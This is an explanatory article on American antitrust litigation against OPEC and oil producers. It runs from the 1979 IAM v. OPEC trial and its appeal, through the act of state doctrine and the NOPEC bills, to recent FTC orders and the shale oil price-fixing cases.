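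Financial markets still react to OPEC's announcements. The University of Erfurt's *New working paper* describes research finding that the dollar used to fall when OPEC announced a smaller oil supply than traders expected, but now rises, as the United States has become a net exporter of petroleum.

The United Arab Emirates provides the clearest sign that a recent quota restrained a member. If its quota had not held down its output and membership had brought it prestige, as Colgan's theory suggests, the country would have had little reason to leave OPEC to produce more. By contrast, Kazakhstan's quota did little to restrain it, and Angola's output fell after it left OPEC.

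The Emirates' departure from OPEC could allow a better version of Colgan's comparison of output before and after joining, because this time a country with a lot of idle capacity has left a working quota system. The war has disrupted exports from the Gulf, so output in 2026 can't be used for this comparison. Once the Emirates can ship freely, a rise of a million barrels a day or more from its existing wells would be good evidence that the quota had held down its output.

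## International Association of Machinists v. OPEC, 1978–1982

American judges have also had to consider whether OPEC raises the price of oil and whether doing so breaks the law. According to Williams, the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), a trade union, sued OPEC and its thirteen member countries in a federal court in Los Angeles on December 28, 1978. The union's members bought gasoline and worked in industries that used petroleum. The union alleged that the countries had fixed the price of crude oil in violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.

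Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies that restrain trade, including trade with foreign nations. Courts treat price-fixing among competitors as illegal whatever the reason for it, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that the price was too high. *An Exercise in Judicial Restraint* (Wielebinski, 1982) cites a 1940 case against oil companies in which the Supreme Court applied this rule even to agreements that only stabilize a price. OPEC's founding resolution of 1960 proposed to stabilize prices by regulating production. If thirteen private companies had signed such a resolution and acted on it, they would have had almost no defence.

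IAM asked for an injunction ordering the countries to stop fixing prices, and for damages, which American antitrust law sets at three times the plaintiff's loss. The trial court ruled against the union in 1979, finding that the countries were immune from the suit. In 1981 an appeals court upheld the result for a different reason, the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1982.

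### A trial without defendants

None of the thirteen countries answered the suit. A defendant who ignores a lawsuit normally loses by default, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which governs suits against foreign countries, forbids a default judgment against them unless the plaintiff proves its case. The trial judge, A. Andrew Hauk, therefore held a full trial. Hauk (1979), in *Intern. Ass'n of Machinists v. Org'n of Petroleum*, describes trying to find someone to argue the countries' side. In June 1979 he drew up 18 questions about the case, invited answers from anyone who knew the subject, and ordered IAM to send the questions to several federal departments and to every state.

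Hauk received eleven briefs. The attorneys general of 17 states, including Texas, urged him not to dismiss the case. The federal government did not reply, and Hauk later wrote that it was perhaps "hoping this storm would blow over".

Two outside groups argued for dismissal. One was a committee of the Indonesian Chamber of Commerce, whose lawyers included Antonin Scalia, then a law professor in Chicago and later a Supreme Court justice. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, Scalia represented the OPEC countries themselves on appeal.

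When the trial opened on August 20, Hauk dismissed OPEC as a defendant because IAM could not legally serve it with court papers. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 1976 statute provides for service on countries, and OPEC is not a country. A separate statute covers international organizations, but only those in which the United States takes part. The thirteen countries remained as defendants. According to The Press' *Oil price suit fails* (1979), Hauk already doubted that they would stay in the case, since earlier cases had applied the Sherman Act only to people and corporations.

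The trial lasted four days, with sessions running as late as 11:30 p.m. Hauk had a low opinion of IAM's three experts and appointed two economists of his own, Philip Verleger of Yale and Morris Adelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After a full day of legal argument, he dismissed the case.

### Why IAM could not claim damages

Hauk had rejected the damages claim early on. In its 1977 *Illinois Brick* decision, the Supreme Court had ruled that only those who buy directly from a price-fixer can recover damages from it. IAM had bought gasoline at filling stations, after the oil had passed through traders, shippers, refiners and wholesalers. Hauk counted the union as eight steps removed from the countries that sold the crude.

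The rule exists partly to prevent a seller from paying several times for the same overcharge. Suppose a price-fixer overcharges a refiner by $1, the refiner passes the dollar on to a wholesaler, and the wholesaler passes it on to a motorist. If all three could sue for the full amount, the price-fixer would owe $3, or $9 after tripling. To divide one dollar among them instead, a court would have to work out how much of it each had passed on.

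IAM argued that in this case the court could easily trace the overcharge, because federal rules let refiners pass on every increase in the cost of crude, dollar for dollar. But refiners could also "bank" an increase and charge it later, when the market would bear it, and motorists could respond to higher prices by buying less. IAM also claimed that OPEC had conspired with American oil companies or controlled them, but Hauk found no facts to support this.

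Under the rule, only the companies that bought crude from OPEC's governments could sue for damages. They had little reason to do so, because they depended on those governments for future supplies and could pass on much of the cost.

IAM could still seek an injunction. An order to stop fixing prices does not have to be divided among buyers, and a hundred such orders have no more effect than one. Hauk followed another federal court in allowing indirect buyers to seek injunctions, and the rest of the case concerned only IAM's request for one.

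### Setting output as an act of government

For most of American history, nobody could sue a foreign government in an American court without its consent. In 1952 the State Department adopted a narrower view, in which governments had immunity for their public acts but not for their commercial dealings. The department still advised courts on individual cases, sometimes for political reasons. In a 1961 case that Wielebinski mentions, it recommended immunity in exchange for the return of a hijacked airliner. Congress passed the 1976 statute so that courts would decide immunity on legal grounds.

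Under the statute, a foreign state is immune unless an exception applies. IAM relied on the exception for commercial activity, which covers acts abroad that are connected with such activity and have a direct effect in the United States. Whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. For example, a government that buys provisions for its army is engaged in commercial activity, even though its purpose is national defence, because private buyers sign similar contracts.

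The result of the test depended on how a court described the activity. Calling it price fixing seemed to favour IAM, since private companies can fix prices and often have. Scalia pointed out that a government which hires soldiers is also hiring employees, and only the second description fits a private business. He suggested that courts choose the description that keeps them away from matters on which foreign countries are sensitive. Hauk largely agreed. In his view, OPEC's members were acting as sovereign states when they set "the terms and conditions for the removal of a prime natural resource" from their territory, which a private party could not do.

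To support this, Hauk cited a series of United Nations resolutions on national control of natural resources, including one from 1962 that the United States had voted for. Oil was also the main or only source of revenue for these countries. Adelman had testified that it was difficult or impossible to separate the OPEC governments' role as governments from their role as oil producers.

IAM replied that the governments now owned the companies that produced the oil, and the congressional report on the 1976 statute named a state mineral extraction company as an example of a commercial enterprise. Hauk answered that the governments had set terms through taxes and royalties long before they owned the companies, and that ownership had changed only how they set them. He wrote that a government may own an airline and still act as a government when it regulates its airspace.

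The comparison supports immunity for taxes and production orders, but it is less convincing for prices. A state-owned airline's fares are commercial even if the state also controls the airspace, and IAM sued over the price of crude.

Wielebinski similarly criticizes Hauk for considering only the countries' control over their resources and ignoring whether they exercised it by commercial means. Much of Hauk's description of the activity also applies to private landowners. In the United States, they often own the oil under their land, and a Texas rancher who signs a drilling lease sets the terms for its removal. In Hauk's description, the activity is governmental largely because a sovereign state is doing it, and the statute would have little effect if that were enough.

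The best reply is that OPEC's governments had powers that no private seller has, such as the power to limit another company's production by law. Libya used this power in 1970, when it ordered Occidental to cut production. This is a good argument for treating production limits as acts of government, though it is weaker where a state company simply charges more for its own oil.

Most early commentary criticised the immunity ruling. Wielebinski lists three articles against it, including Burman's *Restrictive Immunity and the OPEC Cartel* (1980), and one in its favour. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Should OPEC be Immune from Lawsuits* later objected that government-owned companies engaged purely in business should have no immunity. That is a fair reading of the 1976 statute, but IAM had sued the governments, not their oil companies.

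### The comparison with Texas

Hauk also defended immunity by comparing OPEC with the American oil states. Texas and other states had restricted production to maintain prices, he wrote, and the federal government had then helped to enforce the restrictions through the Connally Hot Oil Act. If that was government at home, it was also government when Saudi Arabia did it. (His history is unreliable in places. He has oil selling for more than $3 a barrel elsewhere in the country while it sold for 10 cents in East Texas, but crude had sold for only $1.27 in 1929, before the field's discovery.)

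State-action immunity protected Texas's own limits from the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court had recognized this immunity in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up. The Court held that Congress had aimed the Act at private combinations and had not meant to stop a state from restricting competition by its own laws.

Hauk relied on *Parker*, which only partly fits OPEC. The Court had stressed that the raisin programme was "never intended to operate by force of individual agreement or combination", since growers had to obey it whether or not they agreed. OPEC depends on agreement among its members. IAM accepted that one country might limit its own output as an act of government, but argued that thirteen countries conspiring over prices were engaged in commerce. Hauk called this distinction "ridiculous". He wrote that an agreement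 between governments on how each will perform an official act is itself official, because it takes effect only through each government's own commands.

This account correctly describes how an OPEC decision becomes binding inside a member country, but it leaves out the economic difference between one seller limiting its output and a group doing so together. Laws against cartels exist because of that difference. Congress had also endorsed the Texas limits through the Connally Act but had not endorsed OPEC.

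Hauk found one sign of official American acceptance. In November 1960, two months after OPEC's founding, the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against large oil companies on terms that let them fix prices and limit production abroad when foreign law required it. Those terms excused companies for obeying foreign laws, which is not the same as approving of the governments that made them.

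He also made OPEC look more like Texas than it was at the time. He wrote that price-fixing got more publicity but that control of production was the foundation of the system. Individual governments controlled their own production, but OPEC had not yet set quotas for its members. It adopted its first national quotas eight months after the appeals court described it as working through "a system of production limits and royalties".

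### Hauk's two alternative grounds

Hauk gave two further reasons for dismissing the case, which would apply even if the countries had no immunity.

The Sherman Act punishes "every person" who joins an illegal combination, and it defines "person" to include corporations and associations. Hauk held that foreign states are not persons in this sense. *Parker* had reached that conclusion about American states, and two lower federal courts had said the same about foreign ones. *Pfizer v. India* posed a difficulty because the Supreme Court had let India sue as a "person" under the antitrust laws in that case, decided the year before. Hauk interpreted the term to include foreign states as plaintiffs but not as defendants.

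Foreign states were thus in the same position as American states, which could already sue under the antitrust laws but not be sued. Hauk also saw a practical difference, since a country that sues has chosen to come to an American court, while one that must defend itself there may take offence. Holding that the Act does not allow suits against foreign states seems a stronger ground than immunity, because it does not depend on how one describes OPEC's activity. It also leaves the decision to Congress, which could amend the Act to allow such suits.

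The other alternative ground was causation. IAM had to show that OPEC's conduct was a substantial cause of the higher gasoline prices the union's members paid, and Hauk found that it was not. He blamed a shortage of refineries, federal rules on fuel allocation and lead content, a jump in demand in late 1978, and the loss of Iranian oil, which had nothing to do with price-fixing. He wrote that gasoline prices had risen first and had pulled up the price of crude.

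The claim that little of the rise in crude prices reached the filling station is more plausible for 1979, after the revolution in Iran, than for 1973–74, when the posted price of Gulf crude rose by nearly $9 a barrel within three months. That is about 20 cents a gallon, and it is hard to believe that little of it was passed on. Hauk wrote that he relied completely on his own experts, but one of them, Adelman, had told him that most increases in the price of crude since 1970 had come from restricting output.

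Hauk also faulted IAM for not showing that any of its gasoline came from OPEC oil. A cartel that supplies much of the market can also raise the price of its competitors' oil, so a motorist may pay more even for gasoline that contains no OPEC crude.

### The appeal and the act of state doctrine

On appeal, IAM argued that Hauk had confused the purpose of OPEC's conduct with its nature. The countries may have wanted to control their natural resources, IAM said, but their conduct was price fixing. In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries*, Choy (1981) set out this objection at some length but did not answer it. Writing for three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, he said the court did not have to decide whether the countries were immune, because the act of state doctrine made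 it improper for an American court to rule on the suit even if the statute allowed it.

The two doctrines both protect foreign governments, and they are easy to confuse. The table compares them as Choy explained them.

| | Foreign sovereign immunity | Act of state doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Source | International law, which Congress put into a statute in 1976 | American court decisions, based on the separation of powers |
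| Who can use it | A foreign state that somebody has sued | Any party, even in a case between private companies |
| Effect | The court has no power to hear the case | The court has the power but declines to judge the foreign act |
| Commercial activity | Removes immunity if it has the required link to the United States | Purely commercial acts get no protection, but acts with a public purpose may |

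The act of state doctrine rests on the idea that the president and Congress conduct foreign policy and that courts are badly placed to do so. A president can negotiate, delay, offer a compromise or impose sanctions, while a court must decide the case in front of it on legal principles, at a time that depends on its caseload and the plaintiff's tactics. A ruling against a foreign government at the wrong moment might spoil negotiations the judges knew nothing about.

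### What the Sabbatino decision settled

Choy's main authority was *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1964. The dispute began in 1960, when an American broker, Farr, Whitlock & Co., bought a shipload of Cuban sugar from a company that belonged mainly to American residents. While the ship was loading, Cuba nationalized the company's property in retaliation for a cut in the American import quota for Cuban sugar. To get permission for the ship to leave, the broker signed a second contract, this time with a Cuban state bank. It then resold the sugar, collected the money and refused to pay the bank about $175,000.

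The broker's only defense was that Cuba had taken the sugar illegally and therefore had no right to the money. The lower courts agreed that the seizure violated international law. The Supreme Court reversed their decision without ruling on that question. It held that American courts will not examine the validity of a recognized foreign government's taking of property on its own territory unless a treaty or similar agreement provides clear rules.

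The Court declined to set a single rule for every kind of government act. It said courts should consider how far countries agree on the relevant international law and how much the issue matters to American foreign relations. The more agreement there is and the less the issue touches "national nerves", the more appropriate it is for judges to decide. Congress disliked the result and soon passed a law that required courts to hear certain claims over property that foreign governments had confiscated in violation of international law. That law did not help IAM, because OPEC had not confiscated any of the union's property.

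### How Choy applied Sabbatino to OPEC

Nobody disputed that oil was important to foreign relations. Choy argued that any decision on the merits could do harm. With an injunction, an American court would be telling foreign governments how to profit from their own oil, which they would probably take as an insult. A ruling that OPEC was legal would strengthen its members' bargaining position if Congress or the president later decided to condemn it.

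In discussing international law, Choy found no agreement among countries that cartels, royalties or production limits were wrong. In a footnote, he mentioned examples that the lawyers on OPEC's side had offered to show that governments commonly limit production: the Connally Hot Oil Act, American payments to farmers for not growing wheat, and Japan's voluntary limits on making televisions and cars. The Connally Act example is the only comparison with American oil limits in the appeals court's opinion, and Choy did not say whether he accepted it.

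Choy did not consider OPEC's conduct purely commercial, even though its members were selling oil for profit. This mattered because he read *Dunhill*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, as removing the act of state doctrine's protection from purely commercial acts. Courts must ignore a government's purpose when they apply the 1976 immunity statute, but they may consider it under the act of state doctrine. OPEC's members depended on oil for nearly all their income and hoped that it would lift them out of poverty. Choy wrote that a government acting in the public interest acts as a sovereign, even if it also makes money.

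He added that Congress had not meant the immunity statute to replace the doctrine. A congressional committee had written in 1976 that it was "unnecessary to address the act of state doctrine in this legislation". That statement shows that the doctrine survived the statute, but it is weaker evidence that Congress wanted courts to use the doctrine to bar suits that the commercial exception would otherwise permit.

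### Criticisms of the act of state ruling

The outcome in *Sabbatino* depended on whether Cuba's seizure was valid, because otherwise the bank had no claim to the money. IAM wanted a ruling that the countries' agreement violated American law, which did not require a court to declare any Saudi or Venezuelan decree invalid. The Transnational Litigation Blog treats these as separate questions. *A Primer on the Act of State Doctrine*, also from the blog, describes the doctrine today as a rule for deciding cases, under which a court must accept the foreign act as valid and then go on with the case. On that view, a judge could accept that a Saudi order limiting production is valid in Saudi Arabia and still find that a price agreement violates the Sherman Act.

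Choy's best answer rests on the remedy IAM wanted. In *Sabbatino*, the Supreme Court had to decide who should receive a sum of money in New York, and neither outcome would have required Cuba to change its policy. IAM wanted an order directed at thirteen governments. A claim for damages might have been less provocative, but *Illinois Brick* had already barred indirect buyers from recovering damages, so IAM could seek only the order.

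Choy's use of international law is harder to defend. *Sabbatino* concerned a rule of international law on which countries disagreed, and the Supreme Court was reluctant to choose a side. IAM relied on a federal statute, and Choy admitted that conspiracies to restrain trade are clearly illegal under domestic law. Disagreement abroad does not make that statute less clear, though it makes it less certain that Congress meant to cover foreign governments. But the appeals court declined to decide that question, which was about the meaning of "persons".

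Critics could also question the judges' basis for concluding that the suit would interfere with foreign policy. In *Sabbatino*, the U.S. government had sent a lawyer to argue for applying the act of state doctrine. In the OPEC case, the government took no position before Hauk, although he had asked it directly. Wielebinski quotes a 1975 State Department letter in which the department said its experience gave "little support" to the idea that such rulings would embarrass American foreign policy.

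The Supreme Court had warned in *Sabbatino* that the State Department may have diplomatic reasons for saying nothing, particularly when a private lawsuit determines the timing. Its silence is therefore poor evidence of whether a case will cause diplomatic trouble. But if judges may assume trouble whenever the government is silent, a plaintiff has almost no way to prove otherwise. Congress had passed the immunity statute three years before the trial to keep political judgments out of such cases, and Choy's test brought them back.

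*The Act of State Doctrine is Alive and Well* (2012) defends the doctrine in general against critics who say it is poorly justified, is inconsistently applied, and denies justice to plaintiffs, including those in antitrust cases. In IAM's case, the strongest practical defence is that an injunction would probably have achieved little, because the countries had ignored the trial and could have ignored the order too. A court might have tried to seize their property in the United States, but the 1976 statute restricts such seizures. In *Sabbatino*, the Supreme Court had similarly doubted that occasional court rulings would deter a country already willing to risk an embargo or the freezing of its assets.

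For IAM, dismissal under the act of state doctrine had much the same practical effect as a ruling that OPEC was legal, though the court made no such ruling. The appeals court had declined to endorse Hauk's immunity ruling, but other courts continued to cite it. A federal court in Texas relied on it in 1993 for the principle that only a government can control its country's natural resources. By then Scalia, as a Supreme Court justice, had written two opinions that narrowed the doctrines he had used in OPEC's defence.

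## Later lawsuits and the NOPEC bills

Scalia's two opinions, from 1990 and 1992, undercut both grounds on which IAM had lost. Plaintiffs who have sued over OPEC's output limits since then have still lost, because most of the judges who heard their cases continued to treat the 1981 decision as good law.

### Kirkpatrick and the act of state doctrine

The 1990 case was about a bribe. In 1981 the chairman of W. S. Kirkpatrick, an American company, agreed to pay a "commission" of 20 percent of the contract price to win a contract to build and equip a medical centre at a Nigerian air force base. A go-between passed the money to Nigerian officials. Kirkpatrick won the contract, and the company and its chairman later pleaded guilty to American criminal charges. A losing bidder then sued them for damages. Kirkpatrick invoked the act of state doctrine, arguing that proof of the bribe would embarrass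 Nigeria and suggest the contract was illegal.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence in *W. S. Kirkpatrick & Co. v. Environmental Tectonics Corp* (1990). Justice Scalia wrote that the doctrine applies only when the outcome of a case depends on the effect of a foreign government's official act. The bidder wanted money from a competitor, and a court could award it without deciding whether the Nigerian contract was valid. The doctrine, which Scalia wrote is "not some vague doctrine of abstention", requires a judge to treat a foreign act as valid and then decide the case.

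The U.S. government supported the bidder but wanted courts to remain free to dismiss suits that touched on "national nerves", a phrase from *Sabbatino*. Scalia rejected that position because *Sabbatino* had let judges weigh diplomatic consequences when considering an exception to the doctrine, for instance because the foreign government no longer existed, but not to extend the doctrine to cases in which nobody disputed a foreign act's validity. Choy's opinion in the OPEC case had come close to extending it that way.

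### Weltover and commercial activity

The 1992 case, *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover*, dealt with foreign sovereign immunity. Argentina had promised to supply dollars to local companies that borrowed abroad. In 1982 it ran short of dollars and gave the creditors government bonds instead. When the bonds fell due in 1986, it postponed payment. Two Panamanian companies and a Swiss bank, which held $1.3 million of the bonds, sued in New York.

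Argentina said it had issued the bonds to stabilize its currency, which only a government does. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the reason was irrelevant. A government's activity is commercial if it acts like a private participant in a market rather than as its regulator, and private companies issue bonds too. Scalia, who wrote the opinion, had argued as a lawyer in the OPEC case that courts should describe a government's activity more narrowly.

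### Whether IAM would win today

The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that neither ground for dismissing IAM's suit fits the later decisions. *Weltover* rules out Hauk's description of OPEC's activity as setting the terms for removing a natural resource. In Scalia's example, buying boots for an army is commercial because companies also buy goods. By the same reasoning, limiting output is commercial because companies can also do it.

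This oversimplifies a little, since *Weltover* also distinguishes market participants from regulators. A government that limits private producers by decree, as Libya did in 1970, is regulating them, while one that sells less of its own oil looks more like a participant. Under this distinction, IAM's original complaint mostly concerned commercial activity. In 1978 OPEC's members had no quotas and agreed on the prices at which they sold oil, much of which they owned by then.

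IAM would also have to show a direct effect in the United States. Argentina's creditors could do so because money due in a New York bank account never arrived. A price that OPEC members set in Vienna reaches American motorists through traders and refiners, so the effect is less direct, although it is more direct when a member sells crude straight to an American refinery.

*Kirkpatrick* further weakens the act of state ruling because it supports critics who separate the validity of a foreign decree from the legality of an agreement under American law. A federal appeals court in New York has drawn that distinction in an antitrust case involving Haiti's government. Scalia observed that in every earlier case under the doctrine, either the relief sought or a defence would have required the court to declare a foreign act invalid. The injunction would still cause trouble, however, because forbidding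 Saudi Arabia to carry out its own production decree comes much closer to such a declaration than awarding damages does.

IAM could therefore lose again, but probably for a different reason. Scalia's opinions did not affect Hauk's ruling that foreign states are not "persons" whom the Sherman Act punishes, or the *Illinois Brick* rule that kept the union from claiming damages.

### Suing OPEC itself

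Prewitt Enterprises, an Alabama company, sued OPEC itself instead of its member countries. The immunity statute does not protect the organization. In 2001, after OPEC failed to respond, a federal judge in Alabama barred it from making production agreements for a year. OPEC then sent lawyers, and the judge withdrew the order.

The case ended because the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held in 2003 that Prewitt had never validly served OPEC with court papers. OPEC has its headquarters in Vienna, and Austrian law does not allow anyone to serve papers on it without its consent. Another plaintiff, Freedom Watch, lost an appeal in Washington on the same point in 2014, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Suing Over the Price of Gas*.

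### Suing the oil companies

American gasoline retailers instead sued oil companies that they said had helped OPEC's members fix prices. Some sued Citgo, a refining company that Venezuela owned. Others also sued Saudi Aramco, the privately owned Russian company Lukoil, and Motiva, which Shell owned jointly with Saudi Arabia's Saudi Refining. A federal court in Houston dismissed the suits, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the dismissals in *Spectrum Stores Inc v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011).

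The second group of retailers had tried to keep governments out of their complaint, which the trial judge called "artfully worded". But it repeatedly referred to countries' promises to cut output and quoted Rafael Ramírez, who was both president of Venezuela's state oil company and the country's oil minister. The appeals judges concluded that both complaints were really about an agreement between states.

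The judges relied mainly on the political question doctrine, which bars federal courts from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress, or that have no workable legal standard. The retailers wanted "nothing short of the dismantling of OPEC", the judges wrote, and antitrust law gave them no standard for deciding that. They applied the act of state doctrine as an alternative ground, following the 1981 OPEC decision at length without mentioning *Kirkpatrick*.

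The judges in the *Spectrum* case had better evidence of diplomatic risk than Hauk or Choy. At the court's request, the State, Treasury, Energy and Justice departments had warned in a joint brief that the suits could disrupt oil imports and damage cooperation on terrorism and nuclear weapons. Eleven foreign governments, including Russia and Mexico, also asked for dismissal, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which feared that OPEC's members might pull their investments out of the United States.

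The brief shows that the case was politically sensitive, but the Supreme Court has said repeatedly that the doctrine covers political questions and not political cases. For this reason, the Transnational Litigation Blog argues that *Spectrum* was wrongly decided. The retailers were not asking a judge to review anything the president had done, and whether competitors agreed to limit output is an ordinary antitrust question.

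The Ninth Circuit's decision in *D'Augusta v. American Petroleum Institute* (2024) is easier to defend. American gasoline buyers sued oil companies over the OPEC+ agreement of April 2020, saying that the companies had persuaded President Trump to broker it. The court held that courts could not review a president's decision to negotiate with Russia and Saudi Arabia. That seems right, because these plaintiffs did challenge an act of the president. The judges also applied the act of state doctrine, relying on their court's 1981 decision and again not mentioning *Kirkpatrick*.

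The buyers also claimed that the companies had agreed among themselves to cut output and investment. Unlike the rest of the case, this part did not depend on the actions of a foreign government, so the court accepted that it could hear the claim and dismissed it only because the buyers had not supplied enough facts. They had not said which companies cut output, by how much or when, and the pandemic was an obvious reason for each company to pump less.

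### What the NOPEC bills would change

Since 2000, members of Congress have introduced bills to remove OPEC's legal protection, most of them called the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act, or NOPEC. The bills would make it illegal under the Sherman Act for a foreign state to act with others to limit the production or fix the price of oil or gas. The table compares the bills' main terms with the defences that have defeated earlier suits.

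| Obstacle | Where it defeated a claim | Effect of NOPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states are not "persons" under the Sherman Act | Hauk, 1979 | Makes their joint limits illegal in express terms |
| Foreign sovereign immunity | Hauk, 1979 | Adds an exception to the 1976 statute |
| Act of state doctrine | IAM's appeal, *Spectrum*, *D'Augusta* | Forbids courts to decline a case on this ground |
| Political question doctrine | *Spectrum*, *D'Augusta* | Forbids courts to decline a case on this ground |
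| Indirect buyers cannot claim damages | Hauk, 1979 | No change, since only the Justice Department could sue |
| Nobody can serve papers on OPEC | *Prewitt*, Freedom Watch | The department could sue the member countries instead |

The bills would not help a union like IAM or a gasoline retailer, because they give private parties no right to sue. Only the Justice Department could enforce them, and it answers to the president, so a president who preferred diplomacy could leave the new law unused. According to the *Spectrum* opinion, the department had already considered a Sherman Act case against OPEC's members and decided against it.

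NOPEC also prohibits only collective action. Saudi Arabia could still cut its output alone, and Colgan and others think most of OPEC's effect on oil prices comes from Saudi decisions. The department would have to prove that a cut was part of an agreement, which would be easy while OPEC+ publishes its quotas but harder if ministers stopped announcing them.

The House of Representatives passed versions of the NOPEC bill in 2007 and 2008. The White House threatened a veto in 2007, and neither version became law. Senators and House members introduced the bill again in 2018, as Fortune's *Congress Is Again Pushing a Bill That Lets the U.S. Sue OPEC* (2018) reports. In May 2022, when gasoline prices were high, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version (Amato (2022), in *Anti-OPEC Legislation Advances in Senate*), but it went no further. A bipartisan group of senators tried again in March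 2023, though EnergyNow's *'NOPEC' Anti-OPEC Bill Revived in Congress Despite Dim Chances* (2023) reported little sign that its prospects had improved. The House bill introduced that May did not advance beyond referral to committee, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 3081 NOPEC* (2023), and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Arguments over NOPEC

Supporters of the NOPEC bills argue, as IAM did, that price fixing harms buyers no matter who does it. Senator Chuck Grassley, a leading sponsor, told E&P that OPEC's collusion creates uncertainty and high prices for consumers. A bill can also be useful to a president without passing. AOG Digital's *NOPEC Bills* describes the legislation as leverage over Saudi Arabia, since Congress gives it more attention whenever the oil price rises. In 2026 the Trump administration used more direct pressure, reportedly encouraging two members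 to leave OPEC.

Opponents include much of the American oil industry and administrations going back to George W. Bush's, according to The Washington Times (2022). One of their concerns is that the law would destabilize the oil market, and Axios' *NOPEC bill risks volatile oil prices and blowback from U.S. allies* (2019) warns of price swings. If OPEC's members stopped holding back oil, the price would fall, as the sponsors want, but the world would lose spare capacity that it uses in emergencies. The lower price would also hurt American shale producers, whose costs are much higher than Saudi Arabia's.

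Retaliation is the other main concern. OPEC's members could withdraw investments, as the Chamber of Commerce feared in *Spectrum*, or sell their oil elsewhere. They could also copy the law. NOPEC applies only to foreign states, so it would not allow suits against the Texas Railroad Commission in American courts, where *Parker v. Brown* protects a state's own limits on output. A foreign version of the law would remove similar protection from American governments.

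American officials' actions in the spring of 2020 make the risk more than hypothetical. Sitton's draft order was conditional on cuts by other states and countries, so it proposed a joint limit on production much like the ones NOPEC would ban. The federal government also took part in the OPEC+ negotiations that April, and Trump's adviser Jared Kushner wrote in his memoirs that he had led them. The practical danger to a Texas agency is small because it has little property abroad for a foreign court to seize. But federal officials would find it awkward to prosecute governments for the kind of agreement Washington had helped arrange.

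### Companies that follow a government's lead

A private company cannot claim foreign sovereign immunity, which belongs to states and the agencies and companies they own. It can invoke the act of state doctrine, but after *Kirkpatrick* only where the court must decide whether a foreign official act is valid. Scalia's opinion in that case recalls *United States v. Sisal Sales*, a 1927 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government include in its antitrust case the fact that a company had obtained discriminatory legislation from Mexico. The laws remained valid in Mexico, but they did not excuse what the company had done to get and exploit them.

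American companies have two further protections. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which keeps lobbying outside the antitrust laws, lets them ask a government for a measure that restricts competition. The trial judge in *D'Augusta* relied on it as an additional ground, and according to the Transnational Litigation Blog, the appeals court should have decided the case on that ground alone. Companies may also obey an American state's restriction on competition, provided the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises it.

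In 2020, Pioneer and Parsley could lawfully ask the Railroad Commission for prorationing, which would have limited every producer's output. If the Commission had agreed, they and their competitors could have lawfully obeyed. After it refused, an agreement among the same companies to produce less would have been an ordinary cartel. Each company could still decide independently to cut output, even if it was watching OPEC+ do the same.

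### The order against Scott Sheffield

Exxon Mobil agreed in October 2023 to buy Pioneer for $64.5 billion. In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, alleged that Pioneer's president, Scott Sheffield, had done more than lobby. It said he had tried in public and in private to get American producers to hold back output, and had discussed production limits directly with officials from OPEC countries. It also said that a seat on Exxon's board would give him a larger platform for such efforts.

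S&P Global (2024) quotes a remark by Sheffield that the agency used: "I was using the tactics of OPEC+ to get a bigger OPEC+ done." He had just said that Saudi Arabia and Russia might follow, so he was apparently describing his lobbying for Texas prorationing. Sheffield said the agency had taken his words out of context and ignored his part in raising output from the Permian Basin, the main Texas shale region. Fortune (2024) reports that Pioneer described his efforts as a response to "predatory practices" by OPEC and Russia. That explains why he wanted American producers to limit output, but it would be no defence if they had agreed to do so.

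Exxon settled by promising to keep Sheffield off its board, and completed the purchase. The FTC made the settlement final in January 2025, days before control of the agency changed. Sheffield sued. On July 17 the new majority cancelled the order and a similar one that kept John Hess, the head of another oil company, off Chevron's board, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Tosses Orders Against Exxon, Chevron Board Appointments* (2025). Both men had denied colluding with OPEC.

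The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a merger is illegal only if it is likely to reduce competition. Exxon and Pioneer together had a low single-digit share of the world crude market, and statements by Sheffield, who ran Pioneer, did not show that combining the companies would make collusion easier. This is a strong objection to the original order. The new majority did not investigate whether Sheffield had coordinated output with anyone. It also wrote that the complaint did not accuse either company of attempting to collude, which is hard to reconcile with its own summary of the complaint's allegations about Sheffield.

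### The shale producers' case

Consumers, businesses and local governments began suing shale producers in 2024, and a federal court in New Mexico is hearing the cases together. Berger Montague's *In re Shale Oil Antitrust Litigation*, a page by one of the law firms leading the consumers' case, lists eight defendants, including Pioneer, Hess, Occidental and Diamondback. The plaintiffs say the companies raised the price of gasoline, diesel and heating oil by agreeing to limit production.

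On August 31, 2026, Judge Matthew Garcia refused to dismiss most of the case, keeping 49 of the 54 counts in whole or in part. The companies had argued, as in *Spectrum* and *D'Augusta*, that the suit would draw the court into foreign policy. Garcia disagreed, according to PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Lose Bid to Toss Oil Price Antitrust Case* (2026). He saw the main question as whether American companies and individuals had illegally coordinated their production, and antitrust law has established standards for deciding that.

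Koenig (2026), in *Kan. AG Can't Try To Stop Shale Oil Claims From Local Gov'ts*, describes the suits as accusing the producers of conspiring with OPEC. But MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US price-fixing claims against producers of shale oil* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs have argued the companies' own agreement is illegal whether or not OPEC was running a cartel at the same time. This argument does not require a court to judge any government's quota. The *Spectrum* retailers failed because their case depended on government decisions, and that dependence protected even Lukoil, a private company.

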